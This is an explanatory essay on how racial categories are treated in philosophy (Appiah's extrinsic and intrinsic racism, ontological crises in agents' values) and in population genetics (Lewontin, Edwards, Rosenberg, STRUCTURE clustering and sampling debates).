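# Racial Categories in Population Genetics and Philosophy, and What Happens to Values That Depend on Race

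## Values that mention race, and why a new world model can unsettle them

Historically, "race" meant a division of humanity into a small number of groups by inherited biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Race* lists five parts of that idea: races have some biological foundation; this foundation sorts people into separate groups, so that all the members of a race, and nobody else, share certain characteristics; children inherit it from their parents; each race comes from a particular part of the world; and membership shows in skin colour, hair texture, bone structure and perhaps behaviour. Philosophers and scientists now largely agree that no human groups fit the whole description. Some conclude that there are no races, while others conclude that the word refers to something real that the historical idea described badly.

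That disagreement matters to anyone whose values mention race. A person may care more about the welfare of one race than of another, may want their own race to survive, or may insist that hospitals treat all races equally. These values all assume that people have races. Someone who stops believing this, or who changes their mind about what races are, has to work out what they now want.

### Agents, world models and utility functions

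Philosophers and computer scientists describe this kind of problem using the terms agent, world model and ontology. An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Its world model is its picture of what exists and how those things behave, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Its ontology is the list of the kinds of things in that model. A gardener's ontology includes seedlings and frost, and in her world model frost kills seedlings, so she covers them on cold nights.

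A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Hardly anyone carries such a rule in their head. It is a way of writing preferences down exactly enough to see what they depend on. The preference of an agent that weighs the welfare of some races more than others looks like this:

U = Σᵢ w(race of i) × (welfare of i)

The agent multiplies the welfare of each person i by the weight w that it gives to that person's race, then adds up the results. This is the simplest race-indexed value, meaning a value that mentions race, whether it favours a race, disfavours one or demands equal treatment.

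Suppose there is one dose of a medicine that would raise the welfare of whoever took it by 10, and Ada and Ben both need it. The agent believes that Ada belongs to race A, with weight 2, and Ben to race B, with weight 1. Giving Ada the dose adds 20 to U and giving it to Ben adds 10, so Ada gets it. If the agent learns that Ada actually belongs to race B, this is an ordinary correction, after which both choices add 10 and the agent is indifferent between them. But if it comes to believe that nobody has a race, the rule has no weight to apply to either Ada or Ben. U is then undefined, not zero, and the agent cannot compare the two choices until it changes the rule.

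So the agent needs a fact about each person's race, and people who agree that races exist can still disagree about that fact. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes a couple in which the wife has one Ghanaian and one British parent and the husband's parents are both Norwegian. One of their sons looks like an average Norwegian, and his brothers are darker. Appiah's friend Georg calls the first son Caucasian and his brothers not. Other people hold that the parents' race determines the child's, which would put full siblings in the same race. An agent that used Georg's rule would give the first son a different weight from his brothers, and one that went by parentage would give them all the same weight.

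An agent acts on the race it believes a person to have. Singh and Wodak (2024) examine discrimination against people whose race the discriminator has got wrong. An invented example is a landlord who turns away a tenant he mistakes for a member of a group he dislikes. They argue that the discriminator's attitudes explain his behaviour in such cases, and that the same explanation must hold when he guesses right, so the victim's actual race doesn't explain it. If they are correct, someone can discriminate by race for a lifetime even if races don't exist. The agent's values are unsettled only when its own beliefs change.

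### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its values mention things that its new world model does not contain. An everyday example from LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, is a believer who loses faith in God. If someone has tried all her life to do what God wants and learns that God wants something slightly different, she only has to change her plans. But if she stops believing in God, no plan counts as achieving her goal or failing at it, and she has to rebuild her preferences from what her new view of the world contains.

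De Blanc's own example is in one respect closer to the case of race. He imagines a machine with the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. Somebody then replaces the machine's classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its ontology. The room is presumably as warm as before, but the machine's goal still refers to atoms. De Blanc proposed a mathematical procedure for translating such a goal into the terms of the new model.

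A person who stops believing in races is in a similar position. Skin colours, family trees, census forms and neighbours are all still there, but the grouping that the old value referred to is gone, and many things could take its place. That makes the crisis easier to resolve than the believer's, but also easier to resolve in a self-serving way, since the person may pick whichever substitute lets them carry on as before.

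### Appiah's two kinds of racism

How much a new world model unsettles a value that mentions race depends on the kind of value. Four kinds matter most: an extrinsic preference for or against a race, an intrinsic preference, the wish that a race continue to exist, and the demand for equal treatment. The terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" come from Appiah's essay "Racisms" (1990). He sets out the same distinction at length in *The invention of Africa*, the first chapter of his 1992 book.

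Appiah begins with racialism, his name for the belief that heritable characteristics divide humanity into a small set of races, whose members share traits and tendencies with one another that they don't share with members of any other race. Racialists believe these characteristics make up a racial essence, which accounts for more than looks. Appiah thinks racialism is false, but he considers it a factual mistake and not a moral fault in itself, since someone could believe in racial essences and still think that each race had its own virtues and deserved respect.

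Extrinsic racists treat members of different races differently because they believe that the racial essence brings with it qualities, such as honesty, courage or intelligence, that most people accept as grounds for treating individuals differently. Such a person's utility function would have a weight for honesty where the formula above has a weight for race. Race would enter through the world model, as a supposed sign of who is honest. The preference for a race follows from the two together, so it can change without any change in the person's basic values. Appiah therefore argues that evidence that the races do not differ in these qualities ought to lead a purely extrinsic racist to give up racism.

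He concedes that such evidence often has little effect, and he attributes this to what he calls a cognitive incapacity. People are slow to give up beliefs that justify their own advantages. His examples include white South Africans under apartheid and private-school pupils who still think they won their university places by talent alone after seeing evidence that earlier schooling counts for as much. He would not call someone from a remote place racist if they had picked up demeaning ideas about white people but dropped them easily when shown the ideas were false.

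Intrinsic racists hold that each race has a different moral status whatever its members are like. Appiah compares them with people who think being related to someone is reason enough to care about that person. We are supposed to love our brothers in spite of their faults, and intrinsic racists treat "the bare fact of being of the same race" as the same kind of reason. Evidence about the talents or virtues of other races gives them no reason to change, because their utility function gives weight to race itself.

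Appiah still thinks intrinsic racism is morally wrong. In his view, race without any associated moral quality is as arbitrary a basis for treating people differently as hair colour or height, and treating two people differently when they are alike in every morally relevant way fails to apply the same rule to both. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Extrinsic, Intrinsic & Cultural Racisms* (2014), a philosophy class handout, illustrates this with promises. You may give your mother a birthday present and not your professor, but you must keep your promises to both. The handout also raises the question of whether Appiah has an argument for the moral irrelevance of race or only an appeal to the mainstream of Western moral philosophy. Appiah partly concedes that he has only the appeal, admitting that he does not know how he would argue with someone who announced intrinsic racism as a basic moral idea.

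One person can hold both views, and people often give extrinsic reasons for an intrinsic preference. Appiah compares this to the way Americans explain their disgust at eating insects. They say that insects are unhygienic, though a cooked insect is no more dangerous than a cooked carrot; the disgust comes first and the reason afterwards. His main historical case is Alexander Crummell, the nineteenth-century African-American priest who moved to Liberia and helped to found African nationalism. Crummell had a low opinion of African cultures but high hopes for what he called the Negro race, and he wrote that "a race is a family". Appiah suspects that Crummell's racism was fundamentally intrinsic and would have survived the discovery that race and moral capacity have no connection. He adds that people usually express racial solidarity in the language of intrinsic racism, while those who use race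 to justify harming others nearly always produce a list of accusations, though he insists that this pattern is historically contingent.

It is therefore hard for an observer to tell which kind of preference someone has. Someone who keeps the preference after seeing good evidence about traits may be an intrinsic racist or an extrinsic racist who cannot take in the evidence.

The intrinsic racist's immunity to evidence also has a limit. The evidence Appiah discusses when he distinguishes the two kinds of racism is about what members of different races are like. Evidence that there are no races challenges both kinds, because on his account both presuppose racialism. Someone who prefers members of her own race for no further reason can dismiss findings about honesty or intelligence, but she cannot so easily dismiss the finding that she has no race. Appiah applies this to Pan-Africanism, the movement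 for the unity of African peoples, saying that its original intellectual grounding disappears without racial notions. An extrinsic preference can therefore collapse while the agent still believes in races, whereas an intrinsic one comes under pressure only when the agent's ontology changes, and then no other reason supports it.

Aness Kim Webster denies that believing in races is morally neutral. Her *Moral status of believing in races* (2024) replies to a recent restatement of Appiah's position. She grants that racialism need not rank the races. A society could think one group honest but tactless, another brave but foolhardy and a third kind but self-neglecting, and value them all equally. But she argues that even there, believing in racial essences means believing that individuals have their characters because of their race, which is stereotyping, and Appiah agrees that stereotyping is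 wrong. The argument seems sound against racialism as Appiah defines it. It does not obviously apply to people who believe in races in a thinner sense, as groups with a common ancestry and similar looks but no shared character.

### Continuation and equality

The wish that a race continue to exist does not fit the formula, because it need not concern anybody's welfare. An agent might score an outcome 1 if a certain race still has members in two hundred years and 0 if it has none. To use that rule, the agent must be able to say which people not yet born would count as members. The best-known argument for such a wish is Du Bois's *The Conservation of Races*, published by the American Negro Academy in 1897. *Our Duty to Conserve* (Bernasconi 2009) places the essay in a debate of the time about how intermarriage was changing the African American population, in which it was an open question who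 would count. Du Bois held that racial differences are less biological than historical and sociological. On that view, a race might die out while its members' descendants flourished, if they lost the history and institutions that had held it together.

Most real demands for racial equality depend on facts about race. A hospital that wants black and white patients to wait equally long for surgery has to know which patients are black and which are white before it can compare their waiting times. Equal treatment requires no such facts if it only means that w is the same for every race. In that case w drops out of the comparison and the agent simply prefers more welfare to less, so removing races from its ontology would not change its preferences.

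Appiah's distinction applies to egalitarians as well. Smajdor, in *Facts and ideologies* (2024), asks whether people believe in racial equality because they think the races do not differ in any morally relevant way, or out of moral conviction. She argues that it is a mistake to base moral equality on empirical claims, and also that people who do so usually misdescribe their own motives. Egalitarians whose commitment did depend on such claims would have to reconsider it with every new study, while those who hold it as a moral conviction would not, though they might still need to know which groups to compare.

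### The terms of the dispute about race

A few definitions from genetics are enough to follow arguments about whether people have races. A person carries two copies of most of their DNA, one from each parent. At many places in the genome, the DNA comes in alternative forms called alleles. The frequency of an allele is its share of all the copies in a population. A hundred people carry two hundred copies of the DNA at a given place, so if sixty of those copies are one allele, its frequency is 0.3. A population is a group of people who have children mostly with one another. Researchers decide where to draw its boundary, and they may treat a village or a whole continent as one population. A person's ancestry is the set of people they descend from and, more loosely, the places where those people lived.

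None of these definitions mentions race. A geneticist could record the allele frequencies of every population on Earth without using the word, and we would still have to ask whether any of the groups in the record should be called races. Philosophers give three main answers.

Eliminativism is the view that there are no races, and its defenders usually propose that we stop speaking as if there were. Social constructionism is the view that races are real groups that exist because of how societies classify and treat people. Biological realism is the view that at least some racial categories pick out biologically real human groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses slightly different names for these positions and notes that all three camps reject the old belief in racial essences.

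An agent applying the formula would get a different result under each view. If eliminativism is true, no one has a race. On some versions of social constructionism, people do have races, but a person's race may change when they travel to another country. The philosopher Michael Root points out that someone whom Americans class as Black would likely not count as Black in Brazil. If biological realism is true, people also have races, but perhaps not the ones the agent had in mind when it formed its preferences. One proposal, which defines races by lines of descent, places north-east Asians closer to Europeans than to south-east Asians.

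## Gradual variation: how human genetic differences are spread across the world

In 1962 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone wrote that "there are no races, there are only clines". A cline is a gradual change in a trait, or in the frequency of an allele, across geographic space. Blood group B, for example, is fairly rare in western Europe, more common in Russia and more common still in northern India, and no border along the way separates people who have it from people who lack it. Ludwik and Hanka Hirszfeld discovered this pattern by testing soldiers from many countries during the First World War, and they explained it as the result of mixing between two original "biochemical races". A cline alone is not evidence that two pure types ever existed, although anyone can read it as a mixture of them.

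The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky disagreed with Livingstone more about the word "race" than about the facts. He replied that populations with different allele frequencies are races, a definition under which almost any two villages could qualify. The philosopher Adam Hochman reports in *Janus-Faced Race* that Dobzhansky accepted this, counting every difference between populations as racial and treating "the races" as just the populations we choose to call races.

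The choice still matters to an agent that gives people weight 2 or weight 1 according to race. Suppose an allele's frequency rises evenly from 10% to 60% along a long road. Wherever the agent puts the border, people in the last village on one side will count for twice as much as their neighbours in the next village, who are genetically almost the same.

Real variation may not be quite that smooth. Hochman calls it almost entirely clinal but notes that one team found small jumps in genetic difference at geographic barriers. Other studies, which sampled people more continuously, found no distinct boundary even across the Sahara. *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents* (Serre and Pääbo 2004) also reports gradients when people are sampled evenly around the globe.

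### Distance between homes and distance from Africa

We should expect clines if people usually have children with someone who lives nearby. A new allele then takes a few generations to reach the next valley and may never reach another continent. Allele frequencies also drift everywhere because some people happen to have more children than others, and the drift in distant places is largely independent. As a result, the further apart two people's ancestors lived, the more the two tend to differ genetically, which geneticists call isolation by distance. According to *Detecting individual ancestry in the human genome* (2015), this process is the main reason genetic difference rises with geographic distance. The differences are small by the standards of other apes. Western and eastern chimpanzees, all from Africa, differ more than any two humans from different continents.

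Diversity also falls with distance from Africa. In *A Population-Genetic Perspective on the Similarities and Differences Among Worldwide Human Populations*, Rosenberg (2011) analysed the genomes of 1,048 people from 53 populations at 783 loci, places in the genome where a short piece of DNA repeats and the alleles differ in the number of repeats. In samples of 60 copies per region, each locus had an average of about eight different alleles in Africa, six or seven in Europe and Asia, and five or six in Oceania and the Americas. The usual explanation is that people settled the world in stages, and each small group that moved on took only some of the alleles of the group it left.

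As a result, most of the genetic variation found outside Africa also exists inside it, and regions differ mainly in how common each allele is. Of the alleles that Rosenberg saw more than once, 46.6% occurred in all seven of his regions and only 7.5% in a single region, which was Africa more often than not. Alleles confined to one region are usually rare there too, with an average frequency below 2%. The most striking exception is an allele found only in the Americas, where its frequency ranges from 19% in an indigenous Colombian sample to 97% among the Surui of Brazil. Many Native Americans lack even that allele. Rosenberg found no allele that everybody in one region has and nobody elsewhere has, which is the kind of allele the historical idea of race would lead us to look for.

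Very rare variants don't help draw racial boundaries either, because they are too local. *Genetic similarity versus genetic ancestry groups as sample descriptors in human genetics* (2022) describes them as features of extended families within the groups that geneticists study.

### Different traits, different groups

Clines are non-concordant, meaning that the map of one trait generally does not match the map of another. If they all ran in the same direction and were steepest in the same places, those places would be natural borders. Skin is dark in tropical Africa, southern India and Melanesia, so a classification by skin colour would group people from all three together. A classification by blood group B would group Russians with people from Madagascar. *Self-reported race/ethnicity in the age of genomic research* (2015) reports that a variant of HLA-B, an immune-system gene, has a frequency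 of 13.6% among the Masai of Kenya, zero among the Yoruba of Nigeria and 5.8% among people of European ancestry. By this variant, the Masai are closer to Europeans than to the Yoruba. Hochman concludes that racial classification is "multiply arbitrary", since someone has to choose both the trait and the point at which to divide it.

Skin colour separates populations unusually well. The anthropologist John Relethford estimated in 2002 that 91% of the variation in skin colour lies between populations, a figure that Novembre (2022), in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*, contrasts with the findings for the genome as a whole. Natural selection has favoured different skin colours in different places, and the genes with a large effect on skin colour differ between populations much more than typical genes do. Someone who judges overall genetic difference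 by skin colour will therefore overestimate it. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that using such traits to justify the traditional races is also circular, because people defined the races by them in the first place.

### Lewontin's measurement

Lewontin wanted to measure variation in genes that nobody had used to define races. In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972), he used published data on 17 blood groups and enzymes. He sorted the populations into seven races, which he called Caucasians, Black Africans, Mongoloids, South Asian Aborigines, Amerinds, Oceanians and Australian Aborigines. These were the classical groupings with a few changes, and he admitted that any boundary between them was arbitrary.

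For each gene he calculated a measure of diversity:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the frequency of allele i. H is zero if everyone has the same allele and highest if all the alleles are equally common. Lewontin calculated H for the whole species, for each race and for each population, and then compared the averages. A single population contained, on average, 85.4% of the diversity of the species. Differences between populations of the same race accounted for another 8.3%, and differences between races for the remaining 6.3%. Learning someone's race would therefore reduce your uncertainty about which allele they carry at a typical place in the genome by about 6%.

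The first of these numbers has held up well. Novembre reports that later studies, using many kinds of genetic data, mostly put the share within populations between 80% and 95%. The share between races is less stable because it depends on how people are grouped into races. A 1997 study by Guido Barbujani and colleagues found almost exactly the same share within populations as Lewontin, but about 12% between races, twice his figure. Rosenberg, using seven geographic regions instead of races, found 93.9% within populations, 2.4% between populations of the same region and 3.8% between regions.

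Lewontin concluded that racial classification has "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance" and that nothing could justify continuing it. *Diversity and its causes* (2022) notes that he gave this interpretation ten lines, after more than 17 pages of statistics. The percentages show that race is a poor guide to any one gene, but deciding whether 6.3% is too little for a group to count as a race requires a separate standard. Lewontin had one in mind. A textbook he co-wrote in 1960 describes fruit flies from three places in western North America as distinct geographical races. Among those flies, the genetic variation in bristle number between places was about four times that between individuals. The ratio is far lower at a typical human gene.

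### Edwards's reply

In *Human genetic diversity*, Edwards (2003) called Lewontin's conclusion a fallacy. He accepted the percentages but objected that Lewontin had looked at genes one at a time. Many genes together can identify a person's group even when each provides very little information about it.

Edwards's example needs only two equally large groups, A and B, and a place in the genome with two alleles, plus and minus. The frequency of plus is 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B. To keep the arithmetic short, each person has one copy of the DNA instead of two. The variance of an allele with frequency p is p(1 − p), which comes to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 inside each group. In the two groups together plus has a frequency of 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Geneticists use the name FST for the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them:

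FST = 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16

So 84% of the variation is within the groups, very close to Lewontin's figure.

Now suppose we have Ada's DNA and want to guess her group. If we look at one place and find plus, we should guess A, and if we find minus, B. This rule fails 30% of the time. If we look at 11 places, all with the same frequencies, we can count the pluses and guess A when there are six or more. Should Ada really belong to A, we will be wrong only if she has minus at six or more places, though the chance of minus at each is only 0.3. Edge and Rosenberg (2015), in *Implications of the apportionment of human genetic diversity*, set out the general formula, which for 11 places gives:

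P(error) = Σᵢ₌₆¹¹ (11 choose i) × 0.3ⁱ × 0.7¹¹⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.08

With 101 places, the rule fails for about one person in 80,000, because members of A have about 71 pluses on average, members of B have about 30, and very few people are far enough from their group's average to fall on the other side of the middle. Yet FST is still 0.16 at each place, and 84% of the variation across all 101 is still within the groups, because each new place adds variation within and between the groups in the same proportions as the first.

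Lewontin and Edwards were therefore answering different questions. Lewontin asked how well we can predict a gene from a person's race, and Edwards asked how well we can predict a person's group from many genes. Novembre argues that the two results don't contradict each other, and Edwards later said in an interview that "there are two problems". Edwards does refute a popular version of Lewontin's claim, that nobody can predict a person's race from their genes. An agent whose values weight people by race could use his method to predict a stranger's race, and so which weight to apply, if it had a list of races and DNA samples from each.

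The method does not show that the groups on the list are races. In 1976 Richard Spielman and Peter Smouse used several genes at once to assign people in the Amazon to their villages, and did better than chance, but nobody infers from this that each village is a race. Hochman points out more generally that success in sorting people into categories shows that some structure exists, not that those categories are better than others. Edwards's example also contains nobody in between. If people lived all along the road from A to B, those halfway would have plus at about half the places, and the rule would assign them to A or B almost at random. Whether DNA can also supply the list of groups depends on the clustering programs that geneticists began to use around 2000.

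Edwards ended by warning that it is a dangerous mistake to rest moral equality on biological similarity, because any dissimilarity found later would become an argument for inequality. Smajdor makes much the same objection to basing equality on empirical claims.

### How often strangers are more alike than neighbours

People often take Lewontin's figures to mean that two people of different races may well be more alike than two people of the same race. Witherspoon, Wooding and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Genetic similarities within and between human populations*. They defined ω (omega) as how often a random pair of people from two different populations is genetically more similar than a random pair from a single population. ω is 0 if people are always more like members of their own population, and 0.5 if belonging to the same population makes no difference to how alike two people are.

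The popular claim that two people from different populations can be more genetically similar than two people from the same population holds for small samples of DNA but not for whole genomes. When 100 places in the genome were compared, this happened in about 20% of comparisons (ω ≈ 20%). With many thousands of places and geographically separated populations, it never happened.

Sorting people into groups takes far less DNA. Using only 50 places, Witherspoon and colleagues misclassified three out of 165 sub-Saharan Africans and Europeans. Edwards's example helps to explain why sorting is easier. At 100 places, two people from the same group match at 58 on average and two people from different groups at 42, each with a standard deviation of about 5. These figures imply that a mixed pair will match at more places than a same-group pair about once in a hundred comparisons, even though counting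 pluses almost never puts anyone in the wrong group. The count compares one person with a group average, whereas ω compares individuals with each other, so the result is more affected by individual variation. Real populations usually differ less at each place than Edwards's groups do, so the real ω is higher.

One well-known comparison seems to conflict with the finding for whole genomes. *Self-reported race/ethnicity in the age of genomic research* cites the genomes of two American scientists of European origin, James Watson and Craig Venter, and a Korean scientist, Seong-Jin Kim. Watson and Venter shared fewer single-letter variants with each other (461,000) than either shared with Kim (569,000 for Watson and 481,000 for Venter). This is weak evidence because it concerns only three people, and because different teams read the genomes with different machines, so the counts may partly reflect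 how many variants each team missed.

A better reason for caution is that "geographically separated" has no fixed meaning. *On the Apportionment of Population Structure* (2016) found that ω was zero for the Adygei of the Caucasus and the Uygur of western China, but above zero for the Maya and the Surui, even though FST was four times as high for the second pair. The two measures can rank pairs of populations differently. Liu (2023) also shows mathematically that when two populations are unequally diverse, members of one can differ more from each other, on average, than from members of the other, but that this can't be true of both populations.

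### From genes to traits

Someone with an extrinsic preference cares about qualities such as honesty or intelligence, and wants to know whether races differ in them. Edge and Rosenberg showed that two groups can be told apart by a hundred genes without differing greatly in a trait that a hundred genes influence. They added to Edwards's example a trait that depends entirely on many genes with equal effects, and assumed that natural selection had not acted on it. The allele that is more common in group A is then as likely to lower the trait as to raise it, so the differences tend to cancel out. However many genes are involved, the trait is about as useful for predicting a person's group as a single gene is. For that kind of trait, Lewontin's figures are a better guide than Edwards's.

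Selection can break the pattern, as it did for skin colour, and Novembre says nobody yet knows how far it has done so for other traits. Many population geneticists think selection is unlikely to have made groups differ in behaviour, and that any such differences would be negligible compared with the known effects of environment. Others expect that some group differences exist and want society to prepare for their discovery. In a lecture at Berkeley in 2003, Lewontin conceded that his work did not rule out a gene that affected behaviour and varied between populations, but added that nobody had ever found one.

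## Ancestry clusters: how they are computed and what they depend on

Edwards's method requires a list of groups and DNA samples from each before it can assign anyone to a group. Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly (2000), in *Inference of Population Structure Using Multilocus Genotype Data*, described a program called STRUCTURE that produces the groups itself. The user supplies people's DNA and chooses the number of ancestry clusters, K. The program then divides the sample into K clusters, each with distinctive allele frequencies, without using information about where people come from or what race they consider themselves to be.

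In 2002 a team that included Pritchard ran the program on people from around the world, and with K = 5 the clusters roughly matched the continents. Some readers took this as genetic support for the traditional races. The strength of that support depends on how much of the result came from the DNA rather than the researchers' choices.

### The STRUCTURE model

The model behind STRUCTURE assumes that everyone's DNA comes from K source populations. Nobody needs to have observed these populations. They are whatever groups would best explain the DNA in the sample. Each has its own allele frequencies at every marker, a marker being a place in the genome where researchers read people's DNA. We can write p(k,l) for the frequency of an allele at marker l in population k. Each person i also has a membership share q(i,k), the proportion of their genome that comes from population k, and a person's shares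 add up to 1. The chance that a given copy of person i's DNA has the allele at marker l is then:

r(i,l) = Σₖ q(i,k) × p(k,l)

Suppose K is 2 and the source populations are Edwards's groups, so the plus allele has a frequency of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. If someone has a quarter of their ancestry from A and three quarters from B, each of their two copies is plus with probability 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. The model treats the two copies as independent draws, which gives a 16% chance of two pluses, 48% of one and 36% of none.

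If we knew the allele frequencies, we could work out the membership shares. Pritchard's textbook chapter *Population structure* (2024) explains the simplest case, in which each person comes entirely from one population. Suppose Ada has two pluses at one marker, one at another and two at a third. The probability of this result is 0.49 × 0.42 × 0.49 ≈ 0.101 if she comes from A and 0.09 × 0.42 × 0.09 ≈ 0.003 if she comes from B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she comes from A is now 97%. Conversely, if we knew which population everyone came from, we could find the frequencies by counting alleles.

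At the start we know neither, so STRUCTURE alternates between the two calculations:

1. Assign everyone to clusters at random.
2. Estimate each cluster's allele frequencies as if the assignments were correct.
3. Estimate everyone's membership as if those frequencies were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

A random start can work because later rounds enlarge a small initial imbalance. If half the sample comes from A and half from B, a random division will almost always put slightly more of A's members in one cluster than in the other. This makes Plus slightly more common in that cluster, so A's members fit slightly better there, and the next round moves more of them in.

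The program can find the division because mixing two populations creates correlations between markers. Within A or B alone, having plus at one marker doesn't make plus at a distant marker more likely. In the combined sample, a copy with plus at one marker has plus at another 58% of the time instead of 50%, because the first plus is evidence that the person comes from A. Dividing the sample correctly removes this correlation, and STRUCTURE, roughly, searches for the division that removes as much of it as possible.

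At each step, the program draws an estimate at random from the plausible values instead of taking the best one, and the user averages the results of many rounds. Pritchard and colleagues typically discarded the first 30,000 rounds and used the next million. A faster successor, ADMIXTURE, searches for the single set of frequencies and shares that makes the observed DNA most probable. Both programs produce K numbers for each person, which researchers usually draw as a thin vertical bar with up to K colours. The clusters have no names, and swapping cluster 1 with cluster 2 would fit the data equally well. Researchers add a label such as "African" after seeing who is in the cluster.

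### What the user chooses

The user first chooses the number of clusters (K), the people and markers to include, and some assumptions about how populations are related. The program then estimates the allele frequencies and membership shares from the DNA. Each of the user's choices can change the clusters.

STRUCTURE can roughly estimate which K fits best. In one test, Pritchard and colleagues used seven markers from 155 Taita thrushes, an endangered Kenyan bird, caught in four patches of forest. The researchers did not know the locations until after the analysis. The estimate gave three clusters a probability of over 99%, and all but a handful of the birds fell into clusters that matched where they had been caught. The four birds from the smallest patch were grouped with those from a nearby patch. Even so, the researchers called the assumptions behind this estimate of K "dubious at best"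 and advised using it only as a guide.

Choosing K is harder for human populations because they contain groups within groups and much of the variation between them is gradual. *Population structure* compares choosing K to sorting groceries, where reasonable people can disagree about whether beer and tea belong together, or whether frozen peas are more like onions or ice cream. Raising K usually adds finer divisions. Pritchard therefore treats the program as a way of looking at data and thinks there is usually no single true K. Many researchers publish results for several values of K.

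The choice of which people to sample can create clusters by itself. Pritchard and colleagues imagined a species spread over a continuous plain, whose members rarely move far, so that allele frequencies change gradually from place to place. A biologist who sampled five separate spots might find five clusters, and one who sampled eight might find eight, because the number would depend only on where they sampled. The same could happen on the long road in the previous section.

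Changing who is sampled has also changed the clusters found in real human data. Lawson, van Dorp and Falush (2018), in *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots*, compare two worldwide analyses with K = 2. The first included only a few Melanesians, and Native Americans formed the unmixed group at one end. For the second, Jonathan Friedlaender and colleagues roughly doubled the sample by adding people from Melanesia. People from Papua New Guinea then formed one supposed source population, western Eurasians and Africans formed the other, and East Asians appeared to be a mixture of the two.

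The number of markers matters because each one carries little information. In a simulation with two populations and five markers, the estimate favoured three clusters, with a probability of 58%. With 15 markers, it gave the correct number, two, a probability of 99.9%. With 30 markers, Pritchard and colleagues could separate 72 Africans from 90 Europeans almost completely, but could not separate Europeans from Asians. The kind of marker seems to matter less. Most of the early worldwide studies counted repeated pieces of DNA, while *Geographical Affinities of the HapMap Samples* (2009) used 5,254 single-letter variants and also found clusters that matched regions of the world, with the regions becoming smaller as K rose from 2 to 7.

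### Principal component analysis

Geneticists also use principal component analysis, which doesn't sort people into clusters. It treats each person as a point in a space with one dimension for each marker, so two markers would give points on a flat graph, and a hundred thousand markers give points in a hundred thousand dimensions. The analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining spread, and so on. A plot of people's positions along the first two directions often shows most of the large-scale pattern.

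In 2008 John Novembre and colleagues did this with 1,387 Europeans. After a slight rotation, the plot looked like a map of Europe, with most nationalities about where their countries are. People who live between two countries' centres tend to fall between them on such a plot, so it shows gradual variation better than a list of clusters does. According to *Population structure*, the two methods are closely related mathematically, since both predict a person's alleles by adding up weighted factors. STRUCTURE's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so people read them as shares of ancestry. The results of both methods depend on who is in the sample.

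### Five clusters, or six

The 2002 study, led by Noah Rosenberg, used 377 markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations, most of them indigenous to the places where they lived. With K = 3, the clusters corresponded to Africa, to Europe with western and central Asia, and to East Asia with the Americas. With K = 4, Native Americans separated from East Asians. With K = 5, the people of Oceania also had their own cluster, alongside those for Africa, East Asia, the Americas, and Eurasia from Europe to Pakistan.

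With K = 6, the new cluster consisted mostly of the Kalash, a small and isolated people in the mountains of north-west Pakistan. Allele frequencies drift quickly in small populations whose members rarely marry outsiders, so they can become distinctive in a fairly short time. STRUCTURE picks out distinctive frequencies whether they developed over two thousand years or fifty thousand. Serre and Pääbo remark that the Kalash can hardly be a major subdivision of the human species.

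An agent that weighted people by cluster would therefore have to choose K first. It would have to give a Kalash woman and a French woman about the same weight at K = 5, but could give them different weights at K = 6 without having learned anything new about either. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer, who defends a form of biological realism, relies on the K = 5 result. *The risk of biological race* (2025) objects that even these clusters match the supposed continental populations imperfectly, because it is unclear why people in Central and South Asia should belong to the same population as Europeans.

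Only 3 to 5% of the genetic variation in the same data was between major regions, so the clusters did not mean that the continents were very different genetically. The program could still separate them for the reason Edwards gave. *Re-situations of scientific knowledge* (Griesemer and Barragán 2022) traces how newspapers and other scientists soon brought the result into arguments about race, although the study had discussed ancestry and avoided the word "race". By 2022, more than 3,000 publications had cited the study.

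### The dispute over uneven sampling

Serre and Pääbo suspected that the clusters came from gaps in the sample. They first compared two small sets of people, using 20 markers and two clusters (K = 2). One set contained 89 people from 15 populations in western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and south-east Asia, with nobody from the places in between. Of these people, 83% fell almost entirely into one of the two clusters, which separated Africans from everyone else. The second set contained 90 people spread across the inhabited world, including the areas where Africa, Asia and Europe meet. All of them came out as roughly even mixtures of the two clusters.

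Serre and Pääbo then reanalysed the data from the 2002 study, using about five people from each population, 261 in all. Most people now appeared to be mixtures of two or three clusters, in proportions that changed gradually with geography, for example from west to east across Eurasia. They concluded that gradients describe human variation better than continental groups do.

But Serre and Pääbo had changed an assumption about allele frequencies as well as the sample. The 2002 analysis assumed that allele frequencies in different clusters are correlated, as they should be if all the clusters descend from the same ancestors, while theirs assumed no correlation. When they ran the same 261 people through the program with the original assumption, the continental clusters reappeared, so evening out the sample was not enough to remove them.

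Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues responded in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design* (2005) with 367,220 runs of STRUCTURE, drawing on 993 markers from 1,048 people in 53 populations. They varied the number of clusters (K), the number of markers, the number of people, how evenly the people were spread over the globe, and whether allele frequencies were assumed to be correlated across populations. They scored each run on how strongly people belonged to single clusters, from 0 if everyone is an equal mixture of all the clusters to 1 if each person belongs entirely to one.

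With the other choices held fixed, the number of people sampled accounted on average for about half of the variation in the score, and the number of markers accounted for a little less. How evenly the sample was spread accounted for less than 5%, and more even samples usually produced slightly stronger clusters, the opposite of what Serre and Pääbo had predicted. The assumption about correlation also made a large difference. Rosenberg and colleagues defended their original choice by arguing that allele frequencies are strongly correlated across human populations. Their defense seems right, since an analysis that ignores this correlation will miss small differences.

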